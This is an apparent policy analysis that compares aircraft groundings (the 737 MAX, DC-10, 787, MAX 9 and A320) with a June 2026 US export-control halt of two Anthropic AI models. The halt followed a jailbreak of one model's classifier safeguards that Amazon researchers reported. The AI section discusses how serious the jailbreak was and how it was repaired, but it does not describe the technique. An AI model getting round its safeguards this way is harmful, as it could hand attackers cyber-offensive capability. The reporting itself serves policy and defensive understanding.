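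Ron Epstein, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated in January 2020 that the bill for the grounding could reach $20 billion, excluding settlements with victims' families. Banks were still using that figure for direct costs in November 2020. Boeing's shares lost about $40 billion in value within two weeks of the second crash, but adding that loss to the bill would count some costs twice, because the share price fell partly in anticipation of them.

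### Separating the grounding from the pandemic

Boeing published the $18.6 billion estimate in January 2020, before air travel collapsed, so it includes almost no pandemic effects. Only one part of it, the $4 billion in factory costs, was mostly a forecast for the year ahead.

The grounding's costs are harder to separate from other losses in 2020. Boeing's airliner division lost $13.8 billion that year, twice as much as in 2019, but the MAX was not the main reason. Boeing (2021) attributes $6.5 billion of the loss to a charge on another aircraft, the 777X, and also cites the pandemic and production problems with the 787. The pandemic also reduced the grounding's cost to airlines, which had few passengers and little use for the missing aircraft.

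Lost orders are the hardest cost to divide between the grounding and the pandemic. In November 2020, banks put Boeing's indirect costs at more than $60 billion, for about 1,200 lost sales. Customers cancelled 183 MAX orders in 2019, before the pandemic could have been a reason, and 641 in 2020. Many of the 2020 cancellations can't be assigned to one cause, because they probably would not have happened without both. The pandemic left airlines with too many aircraft, and the long delay in deliveries gave some of them a contractual right to cancel without penalty. The grounding clearly mattered, since Airbus, which faced only the pandemic, took more orders than it lost that year.

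### The effect on the US economy

Boeing was spending $45 billion a year with 13,600 American suppliers, which employed 1.3 million people. In January 2020 the US treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the MAX could take as much as half a percentage point off that year's economic growth.

Half a percentage point is too high for a full year. Half a percent of US output was more than $100 billion, about as much as Boeing's entire revenue in 2018, but the delayed MAX revenue came to about $22 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of output. Half a point is plausible for a single quarter, because the United States reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which multiplies a sudden drop by about four. Losing 0.1 percent of output in one quarter would therefore lower the reported growth rate by about 0.4 points.

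The effect on the economy should also have come mainly in 2020. Economic statistics count an aircraft when the factory builds it, even if no airline takes delivery, and Boeing kept building the MAX throughout 2019. The pandemic then shrank the economy by so much more that nobody could measure the MAX's effect.

### Why airlines could cope

The 387 MAX aircraft made up less than 2 percent of the world's well over 20,000 airline jets. Even Southwest, which had the largest MAX fleet in the United States, had only 34 among its roughly 750 aircraft.

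The rest of Southwest's fleet was older 737s, which its pilots could already fly. Boeing had designed the MAX to be similar to these planes, so it was easy to replace. Other airlines kept older jets longer or used Airbus A320s. They still cancelled thousands of flights, because they had planned their schedules around new aircraft that did not arrive. Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by about $830 million, but the airline made a profit of $2.3 billion that year.

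Airlines did not recover all their losses from Boeing. Their employees lost income too, and the Southwest pilots' union sued Boeing for more than $100 million in lost pay. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air were still suing Boeing in 2026, claiming it had overstated the aircraft's safety to make the sale, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

The timing also kept the cost down. The MAX had been in service for less than two years, and Boeing was building dozens more every month. If the authorities had found the fault five years later, they would have had to ground a much larger fleet, with fewer older aircraft left to replace it. An AI model is likewise easier to withdraw before businesses have rebuilt their work around it.

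### Boeing kept building

After the grounding, Boeing kept building the aircraft but slowed production to 42 a month. By the end of 2019 it had built and parked roughly 400 that it could not deliver. Its inventories, which include unsold aircraft, grew by $14 billion that year.

Boeing stopped building the 737 MAX in January 2020, though no authority had ordered it to, and resumed in May, six months before the FAA lifted its ban on flying the plane. Finished aircraft were taking up space and tying up cash, and by December 2019 Boeing no longer knew when it could deliver them. If an AI model's use were halted, its developer would not face this pressure from undelivered stock, because a finished model takes up almost no space, but it would still lose the revenue that pays for training the next one.

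Boeing also continued to develop the MAX and take orders for it. In November 2019, eight months into the grounding, it showed its employees the first MAX 10 and took orders for 30 MAX aircraft at the Dubai Airshow. It spent $3.2 billion on research and development that year, almost the same as in 2018, although its revenue fell by 24 percent.

During the grounding, Boeing postponed a proposed midsize airliner to concentrate on returning the MAX to service. Halting the use of a product can therefore delay development by diverting money and engineers, but the company decides which projects to delay.

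### What Airbus gained

| Year | MAX orders minus cancellations | MAX deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 662 | 256 |
| 2019 | −136 | 57 |
| 2020 | −529 | 27 |
| 2021 | 375 | 245 |
| 2022 | 561 | 374 |
| 2023 | 883 | 387 |
| 2024 | 242 | 260 |
| 2025 | 577 | 440 |
| 2026 (to October) | 540 | 395 |

Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and 380 in 2019, while Airbus delivered 800 and then 863. Airbus gained much less than Boeing lost because its factories were already close to full capacity. It delivered only 16 more A320-family aircraft in 2019 than in 2018. By July 2020 the MAX had 4,496 unfilled orders and the A320neo family had 7,539. The A320neo orders amounted to about 12 years of work at the 2019 rate, so an airline that left Boeing for Airbus would have faced a very long wait.

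This may explain why some airlines threatened to leave but did not. Lion Air said the day after the second crash that it would drop an order for 200 MAX aircraft in favour of Airbus. In September 2026 Boeing's order book still listed 251 MAX orders from Lion Air, of which Boeing had delivered 22. Garuda said in March 2019 that it would cancel 49 MAX aircraft because passengers had lost trust, but Boeing still lists its order too.

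Boeing's order book has since recovered, with 4,846 unfilled MAX orders at the end of September 2026, slightly more than when the grounding began. Its deliveries have not fully recovered. In 2018 Boeing delivered 580 aircraft across all versions of the 737, and Airbus delivered 626 of the A320 family. In 2025 Boeing delivered 440 MAX aircraft and Airbus delivered 607 of the A320 family. Boeing's share of their combined deliveries fell from about 48 to 42 percent.

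The grounding caused only part of that lasting loss. The accident over Portland in January 2024 led the FAA to limit MAX production, and a strike later that year stopped it for weeks. Deliveries, which had reached 387 in 2023, fell to 260 in 2024.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The department alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, so the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. The department signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge without a trial if the company keeps its promises for a set period.

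Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021). This consisted of a $243.6 million criminal penalty (less than a tenth of the total), $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The payment to airlines probably overlaps with the $8.2 billion Boeing had already set aside for them.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Two months later Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December for two reasons (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). The government had promised to choose the monitor in line with its diversity policy, which O'Connor thought would bring race into the choice.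 He also found that the deal gave the court too small a role, because the monitor would report to the government and the judge could not penalise Boeing for ignoring the monitor's advice.

The government then agreed to a more lenient deal, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Under it, Boeing admitted that its conduct broke the law but avoided a conviction. The company agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

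These terms total about $1.1 billion. Less than a quarter of that is a penalty, and Boeing keeps control of the largest part. The whole sum is still often presented as a punishment, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) describes all of it as fines.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, but wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep air passengers safe. The government had argued that it might lose at trial, partly because a jury had acquitted a Boeing technical pilot of related charges. O'Connor called this argument "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But courts presume that prosecutors act in good faith, and he ruled that he could not refuse the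 dismissal just because he disagreed with it.

Some of the families appealed. In March 2026 the appeals court found that the Justice Department had consulted them sufficiently and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. It refused a rehearing in May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The new agreement runs for two years, and prosecutors can extend it by up to one more. If Boeing breaks it, they can still revive the charge.

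Boeing's criminal penalties total $487.2 million, about one-fortieth of its January 2020 estimate of the grounding's cost. A manufacturer thinking of hiding a defect therefore has much more to fear from a grounding than from prosecutors. This should encourage it to fix faults before selling an aircraft, but once the aircraft is flying, it also gives the manufacturer a strong reason to play down anything that might lead to a grounding.

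Payments to the families from the second fund were due to begin in September 2026 (Ryan, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, 2026). Each victim's estate receives an equal share of about $1.3 million. The families can also sue Boeing. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026).

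## Other aircraft groundings: the DC-10, the 787, the MAX 9 and the A320

The 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX was unusual because it lasted so long and because other countries began it while the US regulator was still defending the aircraft. Four other well-known groundings lasted between a few days and 100 days, and the manufacturer's home regulator was among the first to act in each case.

| Halt | Trigger | Who moved first | Length | Condition for resuming |
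|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | An engine tore off during take-off; 273 deaths | The FAA | 37 days in the United States, about two weeks in Europe | Inspections of the engine mounts |
| 787, 2013 | Two battery failures in nine days; no deaths | Japanese airlines and the FAA | 100 days | New batteries and chargers, with a vented steel enclosure |
| MAX 9, 2024 | A door plug blew out; eight minor injuries | Alaska Airlines, then the FAA | 18 days | An inspection of the door plugs on each aircraft |
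| A320 family, 2025 | One aircraft pitched down without a command | Airbus, then EASA and the FAA | About three days for most aircraft | Older software, or a replacement computer |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes; 346 deaths | China | 616 days in the United States | New flight control software, rewiring and simulator training |

### The DC-10

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of American Airlines flight 191 tore off during takeoff from Chicago, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. This cut hydraulic and electrical lines, and some of the left wing's slats, which provide lift at low speed, retracted. The crew slowed down, as pilots normally should after losing an engine. They did not know that the damaged wing needed more speed to stay in the air, and the wing stalled. The captain's stall warning had lost power, and American had not bought the optional second one, according to The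 Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

The FAA at first opposed a grounding, and a passengers' association sued for one. The agency then acted in steps, which the D.C. Circuit later set out in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981). On 28 May the FAA ordered inspections of the engine mounts, and the next day it grounded U.S. DC-10s until airlines had inspected them more thoroughly. By 2 June investigators had linked cracks in the pylons to a maintenance shortcut. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing the engine before the pylon, but some mechanics removed both together with a forklift, and a misalignment of a fraction of an inch could crack the mount. The FAA then grounded only the aircraft serviced this way, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

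On 5 June the FAA confirmed that two more DC-10s had cracks, which the first inspections had missed. Early the next morning it suspended the type certificate, which grounded every DC-10 registered in the United States. Time reported that McDonnell Douglas called the suspension "extreme and unwarranted".

Other governments followed the FAA in grounding the DC-10. A British minister told Parliament that Britain had suspended its own DC-10 certificates after the American action (Hansard, 1979). But European authorities let the aircraft fly again without waiting for the FAA. On 18 June, representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines met in Zurich, where a review board approved a programme of inspections and maintenance. Britain cleared its DC-10s the next day, and other European countries did the same. Within days, 13 European airlines had 58 DC-10s back in the air, according to Time's *The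 DC-10s rise again*.

The 138 American DC-10s stayed on the ground until 13 July. That cost their airlines $5 million a day, according to Time's *After 37 days, the FAA clears the DC-10s for takeoff*, or about $185 million in all.

The Europeans only needed to know whether inspections would catch the cracks. The FAA had more to investigate, because it had called the design itself into question by suspending the type certificate. It examined the engine mounts, the airlines' maintenance and the slats, and concluded that the design met the rules in these respects. The result supports the European decision, but the FAA could not have known it in June. The slats were also worth checking, because the plane had crashed when they retracted after it lost an engine.

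### British Caledonian Airways v. Bond

Suspending the type certificate did not stop foreign-registered DC-10s from flying to the United States, so on 6 June the FAA issued *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979), which barred every DC-10 from landing or taking off there. After European countries cleared their DC-10s to fly, they asked the United States to admit the aircraft, but it refused. British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair took the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, to court.

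The D.C. Circuit ruled for the airlines in 1981. American law required Bond to act consistently with US treaties, including Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. The court held that this article lets a state refuse a foreign certificate of airworthiness only if the issuing country has not met the convention's minimum standards. Bond had never accused the Europeans of that. The judges acknowledged that such an accusation is diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government must make it if it wants to refuse a certificate on those grounds.

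The FAA had two main defences. It argued that Article 9 of the convention lets a state restrict flying over its territory in an emergency. The court read Article 9 as allowing a state to keep all aircraft out of an area, for instance because of danger on the ground, but not to exclude one type. The FAA also argued that the European certificates depended on the American type certificate and lost their basis when it was suspended. The court did not decide whether that argument could ever succeed, because there was no evidence that the Europeans had relied on the American certificate alone, and Britain had demanded extra proof on matters such as metal fatigue.

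On this reading, a state can ground its own aircraft whenever it likes, but it can turn away a foreign one only by challenging the standards of the country that registered it. That is a much narrower power than many authorities used in March 2019. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU barred foreign MAX aircraft because they doubted the aircraft were safe, without accusing the countries that registered them of poor standards.

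The ruling did not make those bans unlawful, because an American court can't decide what the convention requires of Singapore. So many authorities barred foreign aircraft, which also suggests that governments read the convention more loosely than the court did. There was little time for a dispute over this in 2019, because airlines had parked every MAX within eight days of the second crash.

The ruling also came two years after the FAA had lifted its ban, too late to help the airlines fly, so they could hope only for compensation. A government can still keep a foreign aircraft out during an emergency if it is willing to lose in court later.

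### The 787

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. On 16 January a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the plane made an emergency landing. The two airlines parked their 787s, and the FAA grounded American 787s the same day.

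The FAA's order covered only six aircraft, all United's. But the agency recommended that other authorities do the same, according to Boeing (2013), and all 50 of the 787s in service stopped flying.

This case makes the FAA's decision to wait in 2019 harder to defend. The FAA grounded the 787 in 2013 even though nobody had died and its order described the cause as "currently under investigation". The order told airlines to modify the battery system, or take other action, by a method that the FAA would approve, although no such method existed yet. The published version carries the signature of Ali Bahrami, who was in charge of aviation safety at the FAA when it waited for more data on the MAX.

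The FAA had better access to the evidence in 2013 than in 2019. One of the burnt batteries was in Boston, whereas foreign investigators held the wreckage and recorders of flight 302. Grounding six 787s also cost much less than grounding the 72 MAX aircraft operated by US airlines.

The battery failures had also disproved Boeing's safety analysis. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, says Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in less than 52,000 hours, more than 380 times the predicted rate. The second MAX crash was similar evidence against the FAA's estimate.

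Boeing redesigned the battery to stop a fault in one cell from spreading to the others. It also put the battery in a stainless steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The FAA supervised about a month of tests, and on 26 April it published a directive allowing flights to resume. FAA inspectors had to approve the work on each American aircraft before it flew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA approves fix for Boeing 787 battery*. Local authorities made the final decision for aircraft based elsewhere, according to Reinforced Plastics' *Boeing to begin modifying 787s as FAA approves battery improvements*.

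The FAA approved the redesign while investigators were still trying to find out why the batteries had failed, AVweb reported. They later traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell. The 787 could fly again before they knew this because the enclosure was meant to contain a battery fire whatever its cause.

### The MAX 9

Some MAX 9s have a door plug, a panel that fills the opening for an exit the airline does not need. On 5 January 2024 a plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 climbing away from Portland. Alaska grounded its 65 MAX 9s before the FAA acted. The next morning it cleared 18 of them to fly because mechanics had recently inspected their plugs, according to Flightradar24. The FAA then required inspections of 171 aircraft before they could fly again, and within days it was keeping every MAX 9 with a door plug on the ground.

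The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) shows why a check that should have taken four to eight hours led to an 18-day halt. On 8 January the FAA announced that it had approved an inspection method. A day later, Boeing was revising its instructions in response to feedback. The FAA then withheld approval of any procedure until it had data from 40 aircraft. Airlines finished those inspections by 17 January, and the FAA approved the final procedure a week later. Mechanics had to check the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, retighten the fasteners and repair any damage. Fortune (2024) reports that Alaska and United cancelled hundreds of flights, and that United expected to lose money that quarter because of the grounding.

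The FAA did not wait for the full investigation, which took 17 months. According to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* and Michigan Public (2025), workers at Boeing's factory had reinstalled the plug without its four bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident. Nobody had properly documented the work, so no quality inspector checked it. The investigators never learned who had closed the plug.

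The inspections could make the existing aircraft safe, but they could not fix Boeing's manufacturing problems, which the FAA handled separately. On the day it cleared the MAX 9, the FAA refused to let Boeing expand MAX production, and a six-week audit then found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing. Handling the two problems separately kept the halt short, because airlines did not have to wait for Boeing to fix its manufacturing.

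### The A320 family

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that it had asked airlines to act immediately.

Only one software version, L104, had the weakness, which was introduced in a package of changes meant to improve safety, called "Safety Beyond Standard". Airbus's instruction to airlines, *ATA 27* (2025), told them to go back to the previous version before the next flight and estimated three hours of work per aircraft. Mechanics could load the old software onto some computers but had to replace others.

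EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the correction compulsory. It took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, after which an affected aircraft could not carry passengers until mechanics had corrected it. The FAA issued a matching order on the same day as EASA, adopting most of the European text. This was the usual arrangement, which regulators had not followed with the MAX.

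The often-quoted figure of 6,000 aircraft is Airbus's count of those "potentially impacted", as EASA's directive gives no total. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed work, according to Airbus. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need the correction, at a labour cost of $255 each. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) notes that the A320 was never grounded as a type, since aircraft without the faulty version could keep flying. Some airlines were disrupted for longer, including Colombia's Avianca, which stopped taking bookings for travel up to 8 December, according to ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*.

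The correction was quick because a safe earlier version already existed. An AI developer can also return users to an earlier model, which would help if an update had caused the problem but not if the earlier model had the same problem.

A halt may also be short only because the authorities started it late. Aircraft with the faulty software kept flying for the 29 days between the JetBlue incident and Airbus's warning. By the time airlines had to stop flying them, Airbus had found the cause and had a correction ready. The MAX also kept flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash happened before the repair was ready.

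### What makes a halt short or long

Neither the number of deaths nor the size of the fleet explains how long these groundings lasted. The DC-10 was grounded for 37 days after a crash that killed 273 people, and the 787 for 100 days after battery failures that killed nobody. The 787 fleet had only fifty aircraft, whereas airlines corrected thousands of A320s in a weekend.

The two shortest halts needed no new design. Mechanics had to restore an earlier software version on the A320 and make sure that the MAX 9's door plugs matched the approved design. In the 787 grounding and the 2019 MAX grounding, Boeing first had to develop a repair and prove that it worked.

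Knowing the cause usually helps, because the regulator then knows what to check and the manufacturer knows what to repair. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick return. The 787 resumed flights before investigators had explained its battery failures. Investigators had identified the DC-10's forklift problem before the FAA suspended its type certificate, but the suspension still lasted 37 days.

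The length of a grounding also depends on how much the regulator decides to re-examine. European authorities cleared the DC-10 sooner than the FAA because they reviewed less. The broad reviews of the MAX were slow, but they made sense because its original approval was no longer credible.

Five cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, but almost all of them made a quick return unlikely for the MAX in 2019. Investigators suspected MCAS from the start, but Boeing had no fix ready. It could not restore an earlier version of the software, because the MAX had carried the faulty MCAS since its first passenger flight. Inspections could not separate safe aircraft from unsafe ones, because they all had the same design.

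## The United States takes two AI models offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours their American developer, Anthropic, switched both off worldwide. The government's restrictions lasted 18 days, the same length as the MAX 9 grounding of 2024. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

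### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

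Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with senior officials on Thursday. Officials discussed it in several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called on Wednesday for FAA-style regulation of AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard about a threat to national security.

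At 5:21 p.m. on Friday Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. The company could not cut off only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

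On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### An export licence in place of a safety order

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It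 had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither was written with product safety in mind, and the letter had little in common with the FAA's order grounding the MAX.

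| | FAA's order of March 2019 | Commerce's letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public | Private, until Bloomberg published it four days later |
| What it stopped | Flights of the MAX | Access by foreign nationals without a licence |
| Whom it bound | US airlines everywhere, and all airlines in the United States | One company, for users in every country |
| Exceptions for repair work | Flights without passengers for storage, repairs or tests | None for Anthropic's foreign staff until 26 June |
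| How long it lasted | Until the FAA changed or withdrew it | "Until further notice" |
| Conditions for ending it | The FAA published a draft and took comments | Officials and Anthropic negotiated in private |

An aviation authority grounds an aircraft because it is dangerous to anyone on board. Lutnick's letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic trying to repair the model's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair. The order worked like a grounding only because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone.

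Export law also has no test for when a withdrawn AI model is safe enough to return. Anthropic could apply for licences, but two Democrats and two Republicans had to ask Lutnick what would persuade him to lift the licence requirement and who would decide. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), they also asked whether weaker or rival models had the same abilities.

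Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had advised companies in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control such access, which suggests that BIS did not already have the power.

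Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that access gives away some of the technology because someone can ask a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train an imitation. But the essay points out that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though engineers can also recover some of the original code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, a theory that fits the government's worry better. But that would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers.

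Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without them. That does not settle whether the letter's other legal ground, the law on emerging technology, required a review by several departments and a public notice, as the four House members had asked.

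An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later. As in the DC-10 case, the halt was too short for a court to do much for people who wanted the product back.

### How serious the flaw was

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick warned in his letter of a different danger, that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no supporting facts.

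Part of the reason may have been a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported this from an unnamed source. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. But the White House said it had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The accounts conflict, and there is little reason to rely on the suspicion without the government's evidence.

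Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. It said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce everything the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. It argued that withdrawing models over findings this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. US officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that they had approved it.

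Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself. But it named the models, so Amazon and the government could check the comparison. If the result was right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

A better argument for the government would have been that Fable 5 contains the same model as Mythos 5, so a small hole in its safeguards might be a sign of a larger one. Anthropic itself thinks people will probably find a "universal" jailbreak one day, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. However, officials could have known this when they tested Fable 5, and it was still true after the repair. If the possibility of a worse jailbreak is enough to halt a model, no model with dangerous abilities could stay on the market. A regulator therefore has to set a threshold for acceptable risk, and the government had not published one.

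Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. More than 120 technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had created an arbitrary licensing system that applied only after a model was in use.

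The government's outside support was more qualified. The law firm Mayer Brown found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it called the worldwide ban unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said Amodei had brought the order on himself with "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amodei's warnings may help explain why officials were nervous, but they have no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

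Some people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and on 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. That request came before a general release, though, whereas Anthropic received an order after its models were already out. Hostility may have affected how the government acted even if it was sincerely worried about security.

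### The terms of return

Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The government knew who these users were, so it needed to rely less on safeguards than it would with the general public.

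For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The repair took less than three weeks, partly because the classifier is separate from the main model and Anthropic could change it without retraining that model.

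The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, much as Boeing's first repair to MCAS covered only the known fault. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards more broadly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the order looks weaker, especially since Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the department.

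Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It would give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to the government, and share the safeguards it built in response.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
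- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when officials and Anthropic could not agree on whether the finding mattered. But the developers are writing it, and Boeing's role in certifying the MAX is a good reason for the government to decide for itself what score justifies a halt.

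The Commerce Department explained much less than the FAA, which published every repair and the reason for it when it cleared the MAX. Lutnick announced on 30 June that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another AI developer could not tell from Lutnick's statement how to avoid the same order or get one lifted.

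Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the controls as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Kessler had already told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

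### What kept running

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. So did Mythos Preview, an earlier version, even though it had first raised alarm about these models' hacking abilities in April. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, but not all of them kept it. The security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed that they still had access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

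The order halted the use of the two models. It required a licence to export or transfer them but did not forbid Anthropic from training them further or developing new ones. Anthropic trained the new classifier, so at least some development continued. The ban on foreign employees' access may have slowed work on the two models for two weeks, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions of this kind do not slow the most advanced development.

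### Allies lose access

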